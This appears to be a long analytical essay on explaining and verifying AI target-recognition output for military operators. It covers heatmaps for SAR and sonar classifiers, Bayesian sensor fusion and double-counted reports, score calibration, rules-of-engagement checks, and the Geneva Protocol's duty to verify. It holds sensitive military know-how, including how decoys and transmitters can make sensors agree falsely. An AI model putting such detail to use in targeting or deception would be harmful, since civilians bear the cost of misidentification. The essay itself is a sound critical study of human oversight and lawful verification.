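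Heatmaps can be useful here, because Fel found them good enough to expose biases in simple settings, and a classifier that relies on the ground under a vehicle is a fairly simple case. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, turned LIME's output into a number that complements the usual score and helps show whether the vehicle or irrelevant background drove the result. An operator could read such a number faster than a heatmap.

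Sonar classifiers have the same weakness. *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image classification* (Basha and Nambiar, 2025) reports that accurate classifiers often rely too much on the seafloor and then do poorly elsewhere. The heatmaps also vary with the classifier. In *Can we trust this prediction?*, a master's thesis on underwater targets, one network gave more faithful and focused heatmaps than another with every method tried, and Grad-CAM did better than LIME. The thesis used only 20 sonar images, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

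### What mine hunters did with heatmaps

*AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) tested heatmaps with operators who classify objects in sonar images for mine hunting. The operators received different levels of help, from none to an automatic target recognition (ATR) label with a heatmap. The heatmaps did not improve the classifications and made the operators slower, though half of them still found the heatmaps somewhat useful.

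This test is closer to the confirmation dialogue than any test on holiday photographs, and its result counts against the heatmap. One possible reason is that classifiers in this field already perform nearly as well as human experts, so a highlight can add little. Another is that a mine hunter has to decide whether a shape is a mine or a rock, while the heatmap shows only which part of the shape affected the software. The result does not rule out that other kinds of highlight, such as part labels, could help, or that heatmaps could help on the rare images the classifier gets wrong.

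### Decoys, covers and unfamiliar vehicles

A highlight can only mark what is in the image, and a decoy is built to share the real object's visible features. The classifier may therefore use exactly the evidence a soldier would want it to use, and the heatmap may show this accurately, even when the object is a decoy. If a quarter of the launcher-like objects in an area are decoys that reproduce every marked feature, the chance that a marked one is real is 75 per cent both before and after the operator sees the highlight.

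A tarpaulin hides evidence from the classifier, which has to rely on what remains visible, such as the outline of the load and the truck beneath it. A faithful heatmap will then highlight the tarpaulin. This shows that the label is based on an outline that many lorries share, but an operator who expects an SA-22 may take the highlighting as a sign of what is underneath.

Unfamiliar vehicles cause a different error, because most classifiers must choose from a fixed list. Many compute a raw score *z* for each type and convert the raw scores into shares of 100 per cent:

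share of type *i* = e^*zᵢ* ÷ Σ e^*zⱼ*

A genuine SA-22 might get raw scores of 2.0 for "SA-22", 0.0 for "lorry" and −0.5 for "tank", which the display shows as "SA-22 (82%)". A new kind of crane truck that resembles none of the three might get −3.0, −5.0 and −5.5. The display would again show "SA-22 (82%)", because the percentage depends only on the differences between the scores. The heatmap would colour whatever made the crane truck score higher as an SA-22 than as a lorry, probably the crane.

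Some software can answer "unknown" when a vehicle's type was missing from its training. Oveis and colleagues used a classifier called Openmax to pick out such vehicles so that engineers could add them later. This helps only when the network can distinguish the new vehicle from the types it was trained on, so it may miss a lorry that closely resembles a covered SA-22.

### What to check before deployment and on the spot

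Developers can do most of the checking before anyone uses the system. They can run deletion and insertion tests with several fills, always comparing the results with those for a random ranking, and count how often the brightest region moves between runs. To check whether the system relies on the background, they can black out the vehicle and see whether the label stays the same, then photograph lorries and SA-22s in each other's locations. They also need to test the system at sites that weren't used for training images.

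To test how the model handles unfamiliar objects, they can leave whole types of vehicle out of the training data and count how many of those vehicles the model labels "SA-22" with a high score. If none of 100 such vehicles gets the label, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and that estimate applies only to vehicles like the ones tested.

The operator cannot repeat these tests, and Wood's objection about time applies to any slow check. But the display could run three altered images through the classifier at the operator's request. This would take less than a tenth of a second at the 35 images a second that Al-Omari and colleagues report.

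| Image sent to the classifier | Invented score | What a surprising result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region hidden | 0.41 | If the score stays near 0.83, the label does not depend on the marked region |
| Only the marked region visible | 0.35 | If it is near zero, the label depends on other things as well |
| Whole vehicle hidden | 0.08 | If it stays high, the classifier is reading the background |

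The fill causes the same problem for these scores, so developers would first have to find out what values are normal when a label is right and when it is wrong.

The operator can also check by eye whether the colour is on the vehicle or on the ground, whether it covers a part they can name and stays on that part as the drone moves round, and whether the terrain is like the terrain in the tests. A second angle may show that what looked like a cannon is a pipe. A good decoy may look right from every angle, in which case the operator needs evidence that did not come from the camera.

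## Finding out which sensor decided the classification

In the second part of Koch's dialogue, the operator asks which sensor, if any, decided the hostile classification. The question arises because the software combines the camera's result with other evidence, such as detected radar emissions, in a process called sensor fusion. The software can identify the deciding sensor only if it records how much each piece of evidence changed the result, and Bayes' rule provides a way to measure this.

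### Four launchers among 200 tracks

In an invented example, the system is tracking 200 vehicles, of which 4 are launchers such as the SA-22 and 196 are other vehicles. The image classifier flags 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles. The signals sensor reports a matching radar emission for 80 per cent of launchers and 8 per cent of other vehicles, perhaps because a real radar is operating near them.

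| Tracks | Launchers | Other vehicles | Chance that one is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Flagged, with a matching emission | 2.9 | 0.8 | 79% |

An error rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but it applies to 196 vehicles, so false flags outnumber correct ones by nearly three to one. Bayes' rule gives the same results without counting vehicles:

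odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if a launcher) ÷ P(evidence if not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 for the flag and 0.80 ÷ 0.08 = 10 for the emission. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 196 by 18 and then by 10 gives about 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79 per cent. This assumes that the two reports are independent once the vehicle's type is known. The assumption fails if, for example, the vehicles that fool the camera are also the ones most likely to have a radar nearby.

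The starting share of launchers, called the base rate, matters as much as the sensors do:

| Launchers among 200 tracks | Chance after the flag | Chance after flag and emission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 48% |
| 4 | 27% | 79% |
| 20 | 67% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

Somebody has to estimate this share before the mission, and the estimate will be wrong if the enemy moves a battery overnight. People also tend to neglect base rates. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) note in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* that even experts commonly do this in their own field, and that many explanation methods do not show the base rate at all.

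### Showing what each source added

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which a display can show as one bar for each source.

| Source | Multiplies the odds by | Adds to the log-odds | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 4 in 200 | starting point | −3.89 | 2% |
| Image classifier's flag | 18 | +2.89 | 27% |
| Radar emission | 10 | +2.30 | 79% |
| Total | | 1.30 | 79% |

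The software converts the total back into a probability by calculating 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.30) = 0.79. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use these logarithms, called weights of evidence, to explain classifiers.

A display that showed only percentages would make the last report look more important than it was. In the table, the flag raises the chance by 25 percentage points and the emission then raises it by 52, so the signals sensor seems to have decided the classification. If the emission had arrived first, it would have raised the chance from 2 to 17 per cent, and the flag would then have raised it to 79. The weights, 2.89 for the flag and 2.30 for the emission, are the same in either order.

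The source with the largest weight did not necessarily decide the classification. Suppose the software labels a track "launcher" once the chance that it is one passes 50 per cent. The camera alone gives 27 per cent and the emission alone gives 17, so the label needs both. If a track history then shows that the vehicle left a known air-defence site, with a likelihood ratio of 8, the chance rises to 97 per cent. It stays above 50 per cent even if any one of the three sources is worthless, so no single sensor decided the label. This is why Koch's "if any" matters. A useful display would therefore show each source's weight and what the result would be without that source.

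Some evidence suggests that people make good use of such displays. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) showed participants the weights of evidence for and against a hypothesis. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than with a recommendation or an AI explanation alone. They were also slightly more likely than those given recommendations to disregard the machine when they should have followed it. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their own tool with ten machine-learning practitioners, most could use it to answer questions, but some struggled with the idea of a base rate, so operators may need more training on the first bar than on the others.

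### From the type of vehicle to its owner

The example only covers whether a vehicle is a launcher, while Koch's question is about a hostile classification. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, describes how Airbus command systems for ships and ground forces get from one to the other. His method extends a NATO standard:

1. The software assigns each sensor's report to a track.
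2. A table gives the probability of that report for each kind of object.
3. A second table translates kinds of object into shared categories, such as "enemy military" or "non-aligned civil".
4. The software multiplies the probabilities from all sources and applies the "force mix ratio", which is the base rate of each category in the area.
5. It proposes an identity, such as "suspect" or "hostile", by weighing the probabilities against a table of how costly each mistake would be.

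The third step can remove a sensor's contribution entirely. Suppose a radar emission proves that a vehicle is an SA-22. If SA-22s make up 4 per cent of the enemy's vehicles in the area and 1 per cent of an ally's, the emission multiplies the odds of enemy against ally by four. If the two shares are equal, the odds don't change and the emission's bar should have no length. A display that shows the emission's weight for "launcher" under the heading "hostile" would be wrong, even if the sensor were perfect.

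The last step can change the label even when no sensor has reported anything new. To illustrate this with the 200-track example, we assume that every launcher is the enemy's and nothing else is. We also assume a penalty of 10 points for calling a harmless vehicle "hostile" and 2 for leaving an enemy launcher "unknown". At 79 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.21 × 10 = 2.1 for "hostile" and 0.79 × 2 = 1.6 for "unknown", so the software proposes "unknown". If a higher alert state raises the penalty for a missed launcher to 5, the expected penalty for "unknown" rises to 3.9 and the software proposes "hostile". An operator who asks about the sensors should be told that the change in penalties changed the label.

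Bodenmüller says military secrecy prevents him from publishing significant results. He reports that the identifications matched operators' expectations, which is weak evidence because those expectations can be wrong.

### What "83%" means

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, labels with a score of 83 per cent are right 83 times in 100. To check this, developers collect objects of known type, group them by score and count the correct labels in each group. They need many objects, because if 83 labels in a group of 100 are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 90 per cent.

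Most classifiers don't produce calibrated scores automatically. A score can rank nearly every SA-22 above nearly every lorry and still be far off as a probability. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable health sensors, therefore describes its classifier's 0-to-1 output as a score that ranks people.

Even a calibrated score becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrated a classifier on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles. Images that score 83 per cent are then 83 ÷ 17 = 4.9 times as common among launchers as among other vehicles. The 200 tracks include 4 launchers and 196 other vehicles, so the odds that a vehicle with this score is a launcher are 4.9 × 4 ÷ 196, or about 0.1. This is a chance of only 9 per cent, but the display still shows "SA22 (83%)".

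Software that combines the score with other evidence can count the rarity of launchers twice. Bodenmüller's system feeds the ATR result straight into the fusion step because the result already has the form of a probability distribution. That works if the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each type, but not if its score already allows for the rarity of launchers. In the 200-track example, a correct score of 27 per cent would fall below 1 per cent, and the operator might never see the track. Stroscher and Schneider, who built a German prototype for identifying aircraft around 2000, specify in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* that the base rates enter the calculation only once.

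### One report counted twice

Suppose the remote carrier's signals sensor detects one emission and sends its report to two command posts. Each forwards the report to the operator's system under its own name. If the software treats them as independent, it adds 2.30 twice:

−3.89 + 2.89 + 2.30 + 2.30 = 3.60, or 97%

The correct figure is still 79 per cent. Among tracks with this evidence, about one in five is not a launcher, whereas the display implies one in 38. Koch lists this problem, which he calls "data incest", among the ways a situation picture can become invalid.

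The general rule is that each new report counts only for what it adds to the reports before it. In the formula that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use, the weight of a second report *e*₂ after a first report *e*₁ is

log [ P(*e*₂ if a launcher, given *e*₁) ÷ P(*e*₂ if not, given *e*₁) ]

A forwarded copy arrives whether or not the vehicle is a launcher, so both probabilities are 1 and the weight is zero. Evidence from two separate sensors can partly overlap. A second signals sensor might confirm the first 90 per cent of the time when the vehicle is a launcher, and 45 per cent of the time when it isn't, because the same nearby radar causes false readings in both. Its likelihood ratio is then 2 instead of 10, and the chance that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 79 to 88 per cent.

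Copies are hard to recognise when networks pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. Bodenmüller notes that military data links such as Link 16 transmit the final identification, and the receiver cannot tell what it was based on. An ally's "hostile" classification may be based on the same emission already on the operator's screen. It could even come from the operator's own earlier click on "Confirm", which another headquarters stored and sent back.

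Stroscher and Schneider had each station send its sensor findings before interpreting them. The receiver can then apply its own base rates, and can find duplicates more easily if each finding includes its sensor and time. The display should show two reports from one sensor at one moment as a single bar. Stroscher and Schneider worked from a draft of a NATO standard. A later edition, *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), has a chapter on combining sources that depend on each other, though a newer edition has since replaced the 2009 one.

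### When the sensors disagree

In the simplest disagreement, the camera image looks like a launcher but the signals sensor detects nothing. How much weight the non-detection deserves depends on how often launchers transmit. If the sensor detects 80 per cent of launchers and 8 per cent of other vehicles, as before, a non-detection lowers the chance that a flagged track is a launcher from 27 to 7 per cent. If launcher crews mostly keep their radars off, the sensor might detect only 30 per cent of launchers and 3 per cent of other vehicles. A detection would still multiply the odds by 10, but a non-detection would lower the chance only to 21 per cent.

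If the signals sensor was switched off or out of range, the lack of a detection is not evidence and the chance stays at 27 per cent. The display therefore has to distinguish "no emission detected" from "no data". Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, warns that a model may be just as confident with a source missing as with all of them present, so an operator cannot tell the two cases apart. He wants the uncertainty broken down so that users can see which missing source is causing it.

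A single total can hide strong conflicting evidence. If the camera adds 2.89 and a report that the vehicle came from a nearby farm subtracts 2.89, the chance returns to 2 per cent, the same as for an unexamined track. Bodenmüller's system tests every pair of sources for such conflicts and summarises the results for the operator. It checks whether a category is very likely according to one source and very unlikely according to the other, and whether the two sources strongly support different categories. It also compares the combined evidence with the base rates, since strong evidence for something unexpected may mean that a sensor or the expectation is wrong.

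Multiplying probabilities can also turn disagreement into false certainty. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, uses a well-known example in which two doctors see the same patient. One is 99 per cent sure of a migraine, the other is 99 per cent sure of allergies, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a stroke. Since each rules out the other's preferred diagnosis, the combined result is a stroke with a probability of 100 per cent. Likewise, if a camera and a signals sensor each assign a high probability to a different harmless vehicle, combining their results could identify an SA-22 with certainty, even though both gave it a very low probability.

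Farrell's alternative gives the stroke 0.01 per cent and assigns the other 99.99 per cent to "none of these", instead of rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. This is a useful warning if the vehicle is of a type missing from the list. But much of the trouble arises because each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had given it just 0.1 per cent, the ordinary calculation would put the stroke at about 5 per cent. Developers who keep Bayes' rule should therefore never let a sensor rule out a type completely, and should still show the operator that the sources conflict.

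Sometimes both sensors are right, but about different vehicles. A signals sensor may locate a transmission only roughly, so that the SA-22, the barn and the farm lorry all lie within its margin of error. If the software attributes the emission to both vehicles, the lorry wrongly gains 2.30. Wewelwala (2024), in *Multi-Stage Fusion Architecture for Small-Drone Localization and Identification*, assigned emissions to small drones by projecting a radio source's estimated position into the camera image and matching it to the objects detected there. Such matching can go wrong more easily when the objects are closer together.

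A match can also become invalid later. Farrell describes an enemy track and a civilian one that cross, after which nobody knows which is which. His system then gives both tracks the same ambiguous identity. If a later picture shows that one of them is civilian, the software infers that the other is the enemy. This saves time, but it fails if a third vehicle was there, perhaps one already parked behind a barn. The display should mark evidence collected before the tracks crossed, because an operator who sees only "radar emission detected" will assume it belongs to the vehicle now on the screen.

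Finally, the enemy may be causing the sensors to agree. If it puts transmitters on decoys, so that 40 per cent of the objects that are not launchers produce a matching emission, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2. A flagged track with an emission then has a 42 per cent chance of being a launcher, but a display using the old ratio still shows 79 per cent.

### When one network takes in all the data

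The calculations above need a separate report from each sensor, but many newer systems feed all the sensor data into one neural network, which produces a single score. Researchers have several ways of dividing that score among the sensors. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) removes one sensor at a time and measures how much the output changes. *ReSPEC* (2026) calculates how sensitive the result for each detected object is to each sensor's input, much as Grad-CAM does for regions of an image. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) splits the output into a camera part, a radar part and a remainder that belongs to neither.

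Removal has the same weakness for sensors as it had for the SA-22's two cannons. If a daylight camera and a thermal camera each show the launcher clearly, removing either one changes little, so both seem unimportant. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026), a medical method, adds separate predictions for each source, each pair and all sources together. For three sensors, the seven predictions are manageable for software but a lot for an operator to read.

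Such a display also needs careful labels. *BioSync* distinguishes between the attention a network gives a sensor, the sensor's contribution to the prediction, and the sensor's reliability. In its tests, a sensor with a small attention weight could still strongly affect the prediction, because its data also reached the result by another route. Koch asks for a level of confidence for each kind of sensor, which could mean either reliability or contribution. The two can differ, since an excellent camera pointed at a tarpaulin is reliable but contributes almost nothing.

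A sensor can contribute to a classification without making it more accurate. In *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), a study of engine faults in heavy vehicles, a network identified the fault in 65.3 per cent of cases from text alone and in slightly fewer, 64.4 per cent, after the researchers added sensor readings.

*Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data* (Vakil, Blasch and colleagues, 2021) is the study closest to Koch's question. It uses recordings in which vehicles try to evade tracking. In one scenario, a vehicle drives into a garage and another of the same model comes out, so a viewer may mistake it for the first. One camera watched the scene while three receivers recorded radio signals without transmitting any. The task was to work out which vehicle was where.

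The radio data included no positions to mark on the video frames, so the researchers turned the data into histograms, laid these over the frames and trained one network on the combined images. They then produced heatmaps, which they call saliency maps. Colour on the moving vehicle meant the network was using the camera, and colour on the histogram meant it was using the radio data.

The network mostly used the camera while the tracked vehicle was in view. When the vehicle was hidden and a lookalike was visible, the maps tended to highlight both the camera and the radio data. They highlighted the radio data alone less often, mainly when the camera showed nothing useful. This is the desired behaviour if, for example, an SA-22 goes behind a barn and a lorry comes out.

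The study by Vakil and colleagues is only modest evidence that the method works. They sorted the maps into the three groups by hand, which they call subjective. They also made the maps from the same frames they had used for training, so the network may have learned to recognise moments in the recording. They did not check the maps by removing the radio data frame by frame. They report an overall score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms, but only the low to mid 0.8s for the first scenario. An earlier model of theirs that kept the inputs separate had done better.

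An operator would also find these maps hard to use. A coloured patch on a histogram of radio noise shows that the network used the radio data, but not whether the signal came from a radar, an engine or a passing van. A report from a separate signals sensor can give the type of radar, the time and the direction, and the operator can check each of these against another sensor.

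## Checking the rules of engagement and the duty to verify

In the third part of Koch's dialogue, software checks the object against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed algorithms can, and the operator confirms the result. Commanders can make these rules stricter than the law but not looser. The rules must always comply with the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) notes.

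Much of that law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the military law specialists Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that it generally accepts the treaty's targeting rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

### What an attacker has to verify

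Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object, that it has no special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. An operator who only classifies vehicles may not be the person who decides to attack, but the person who does may have little information beyond the operator's classification.

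Under Article 52(2), an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working enemy SA-22 normally meets both conditions. Destroying an ally's SA-22 would offer no advantage, and destroying one that has already burnt out might not either. A type label cannot show that this second condition, which Schmitt and Schauss call "oft-neglected", is met.

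Even a working enemy SA-22 may be legally protected from attack. Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if an attack could release dangerous forces, such as floodwater, and cause severe civilian losses. It also protects installations whose only purpose is to defend these sites, provided that their weapons can only repel attacks on the site and that their crews use them for nothing else. Whether this covers an SA-22 beside a dam might depend on whether a truck counts as an installation and whether its crew also fires at passing aircraft, neither of which can be determined from a classifier's score.

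States may mark protected sites with three bright orange circles, so software that detects the circles provides useful evidence that a site is protected. Because an unmarked site keeps its protection, a failure to detect them shows very little about whether the site is protected.

The duty continues after the operator clicks "Confirm". Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. If the track jumps from the SA-22 to the farm lorry after the click, the earlier confirmation does not justify firing at the lorry.

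What is feasible depends on the situation. Verdragenbank's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a Dutch government treaty record, includes a declaration by Algeria that ties the word "feasible" to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. A drone that can circle safely for an hour can get a second view of a covered lorry, but a crew that an SA-22 is about to fire on cannot wait for one.

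The rules on precautions may also require work before the mission. A post on urban warfare from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2019), argues that they oblige commanders to obtain information well in advance. For the confirmation dialogue, this could include finding out which nearby states operate the SA-22, since an operator can't research that once a vehicle is on the screen.

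### How much doubt is too much?

The Protocol has one rule for doubt about people and a narrower one for doubt about objects.

| Provision | What the doubt is about | What the attacker must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Whether a person is a civilian | The person is a civilian |
| Article 52(3) | Whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action | It is not |

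Article 52(3) fits the case of a farm lorry that might be carrying ammunition, where the doubt is about the lorry's use. A classifier more often raises doubt about what the object is, such as whether the shape under a tarpaulin is a lorry or a launcher. The wording of Article 52(3) does not clearly cover this, although Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object. The duty to verify applies either way. If the vehicle may be a farm lorry, its driver may also be a farmer, whom Article 50(1) protects.

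Read literally, both rules forbid an attack if any doubt remains. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have never fought that way. They add that neither the Protocol nor the Red Cross commentary on it specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. The United Kingdom declared when it ratified the Protocol in 1998 that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

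The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, as quoted in a post in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on West Point's Articles of War blog. The Pentagon reversed this position in 2023. Another post in the series quotes the new text, under which commanders must presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

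In the new text, this presumption is a starting point for good-faith judgement, which leaves wide discretion. When the US Department of Defense announced the change, it stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance". Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, calls the revisions significant but confusing to implement. Another post in the Articles of War series disputes the claim that American forces already followed such a presumption.

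Suppose all feasible checks leave a 17 per cent chance that a covered vehicle is a farm lorry. On the literal reading, nobody may attack it. Under the British declaration, somebody has to decide whether that chance is "substantial", and under the American text, whether the information "indicates" a launcher. Schmitt and Schauss decline to set a fixed threshold because they think the necessary certainty depends on the situation. The operator's panel can show the remaining doubt, but it can't determine which of these standards applies.

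### Which rules software can check

Drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, Koch expects that programmers could translate many tactical rules of engagement, such as a no-fly zone, into algorithms. He proposes starting with an assistant that handles only the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person. The operator would be able to query the information behind each of the assistant's results.

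HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe how to build one. Before the mission, an engineer writes the rules in a form that software can process and links them to a catalogue of vehicles, buildings and roles that people may have, such as soldier, civilian or wounded person. During the mission, the software matches what the sensors detect to the catalogue and looks up the rules that apply. For the SA-22 beside the barn, the work might divide like this:

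| Question | What software can do | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in the permitted area? | Compare its coordinates with a map | Whether the position is accurate enough |
| Is a protected site nearby? | Search a list of schools, hospitals and dams | Whether the list is complete and current |
| Do the rules allow attacks on this type? | Look up "SA-22" | Whether it is an SA-22, and whose |
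| What are the people next to it doing? | Label a movement, such as digging | Why they are doing it |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Estimate how many people the attack could hit | Whether the military advantage outweighs the harm |

Even the simplest of these checks can give a false sense of precision. Suppose the rules forbid attacks within 200 metres of a school, and the software measures a vehicle's distance from the school as 215 metres. If its measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, there is a 23 per cent chance that the vehicle is inside the limit. The software has applied the rule correctly, but a green tick would not show this uncertainty.

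The type lookup has a similar weakness. A tick beside "permitted target type" only repeats the classifier's label and adds no evidence for it.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also show why behaviour is hard to check. In their scenario for guarding a military camp, the software detects a group of people approaching but gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", with "digging" somewhat lower. A close-up camera shows that they are children playing. But better images wouldn't settle a case that Schmitt and Schauss raise, in which somebody is digging a hole beside a road. Even if the label "digging" were accurate, an observer wouldn't know whether the hole was for a bomb.

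Koch gives proportionality as an example of a principle that nobody can currently turn into an algorithm. The Protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software might estimate that an attack on the SA-22 would endanger three people in the barn, but there is no common unit for comparing their lives with a safer route for aircraft.

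A commander can replace part of this judgement with a cruder rule. In another scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, an operator asks a chat assistant whether an enemy armoured vehicle is an eligible target, and the assistant answers no because the vehicle has stopped near a school. This rule is stricter than the treaty, since a nearby school does not make every attack unlawful, but software can apply it using only a map. Later the assistant classes a convoy as a valid target once it has passed certain coordinates. This use of a location rule is riskier because the coordinates don't show whether a civilian car has just joined the convoy. The operator verifies the target before approving it.

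Koch's dialogue deals with one object at a time, so it does not fit a legal check that requires comparing targets. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least. An operator examining the SA-22 beside the barn cannot tell from that panel whether another launcher stands alone in a field.

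Passing every check does not provide a reason to attack. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and that armies have often held back, sometimes only because they lacked the capacity. In his illustration, people might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find fifty a day. He worries that this could lead to far more destruction without any breach of the law. A rules check would not prevent that, since every target could pass.

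### Koch's thresholds

Some military reporting procedures already define words such as "likely" by ranges of probability. Koch gives three: "possibly" for less than 30 per cent, "likely" for 30 to 90 per cent and "probable" for more than 90 per cent. In ordinary English, "likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same. "Likely" also covers labels with a score of 35 per cent, which should be wrong more often than right. If the panel replaced "SA22 (83%)" with "SA22 (likely)", the operator would lose useful information.

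Koch considers a rule under which software may classify a target as a combatant only above a certain probability, and cannot attack automatically below it. He warns that setting such a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. That rate corresponds to a threshold of 98 per cent if every target only just reaches it.

In practice, a threshold limits the error rate without fixing it. Suppose the rules set the threshold at 90 per cent, the scores are calibrated, and a force attacks 100 vehicles with these invented scores:

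| Score | Vehicles attacked | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 91% | 10 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100 | 3.0 |

If all 100 vehicles had scored 91 per cent, the same rule would give an expected 9 wrong labels. These figures are for mislabelled vehicles, not deaths, since a mislabelled lorry may be empty or have a family inside.

Koch's warning does not show that people would do better without a number. A commander who demands "reasonable certainty" also accepts some errors, and the phrase gives no way to estimate how many. The more practical danger is that an operator who sees a score of 91 per cent will stop checking, even when another drone pass would resolve the doubt. Article 57 requires that pass if it is feasible, whatever the score. A threshold is therefore safer as a minimum below which the software blocks an attack than as a level at which operators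 may stop checking.

Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany propose a different limit, on civilian harm. The law would presume a strike illegal if it relied on decision-support software and exceeded a fixed level of harm. Alternatively, the law could allow harm above that level only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians. A harm limit also requires a reliable count of the people nearby, which a tightly cropped image of the vehicle cannot provide.

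### Does anyone have to provide an explanation?

None of the treaty provisions above mentions explanations or displays, but the duty to verify could still apply to their use. If tests showed that a certain highlight helped operators catch wrong labels, and an operator had time to open it, it would be hard to argue that opening it was not feasible. This reasoning does not apply to a highlight that only slows people down, as the heatmaps did in the mine-hunting test.

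Policy documents come closer to a requirement but remain general. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB list explainability and traceability among NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI. The Pentagon's five principles, adopted in 2020, include "traceable" but not "explainable". The Pentagon uses "traceable" to mean that technical experts understand the system and that others can audit its methods, data sources and design. A developer could meet that standard by keeping thorough records, without providing a heatmap. NATO's wording also allows an explanation that engineers study before deployment but the operator never sees.

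The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is more specific about the operator. It requires designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Even this does not require highlights, because an operator can readily understand a label such as "SA22 (83%)" without knowing what the classifier relied on.

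The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the states involved affirmed eleven guiding principles, which Koch cites. They later asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus for a review conference in late 2026. The talks focus on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A system in which a person confirms every classification may therefore fall outside any resulting agreement, even if that person has only a few seconds to do so.

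In the United States, the dispute in 2026 has been more about legal oversight than about displays. In March, Human Rights Watch accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening the safeguards meant to keep operations lawful. It said he had removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. This matters for the confirmation dialogue because Koch leaves the complex rules to people, and an operator facing a hard case may need to ask a lawyer.

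### What a log can prove

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB want the system to log everything it displays and every click, and to require a click after each step. They say this will "ensure that informed decisions were taken". Suppose the log for the SA-22 contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | Panel opens with "SA22 (83%)" |
| 14:03:08 | Rules check: area, protected sites and target type passed; proportionality not assessed |
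| 14:03:09 | Operator clicks "Confirm" |

If the clock and records are reliable, investigators can establish what was on the screen and that someone using the operator's account clicked two seconds after the panel opened. They can also see that the operator did not request a highlight or a magnified image. If the log also stores the video frame and the versions of the classifier and the site list, they can find out whether the software missed a school because the list was out of date.

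Logs cannot show what the operator looked at or understood. In the camp scenario, a red warning blinks until the officer clicks on it. The click is supposed to show that the officer has noticed the new information, but the officer may have clicked just to stop the blinking. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) describes a commander who accepts a targeting recommendation without checking it against the rules of engagement. In the log, that commander's click would look the same as the click of one who had checked.

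A long series of clicks is more informative. If the scores are calibrated, 200 labels at 83 per cent should include about 34 wrong ones. An operator who confirmed all 200 was probably not filtering out errors. Investigators cannot tell why from the log alone, since the operator may have been careless, or may have had two seconds per vehicle and images too poor to reveal a mistake. They also should not assume that people simply follow the machine. Shereshevsky notes that many legal scholars expect human approval to become a "rubber stamp", but that this expectation often rests on assumption, and that people can also be reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

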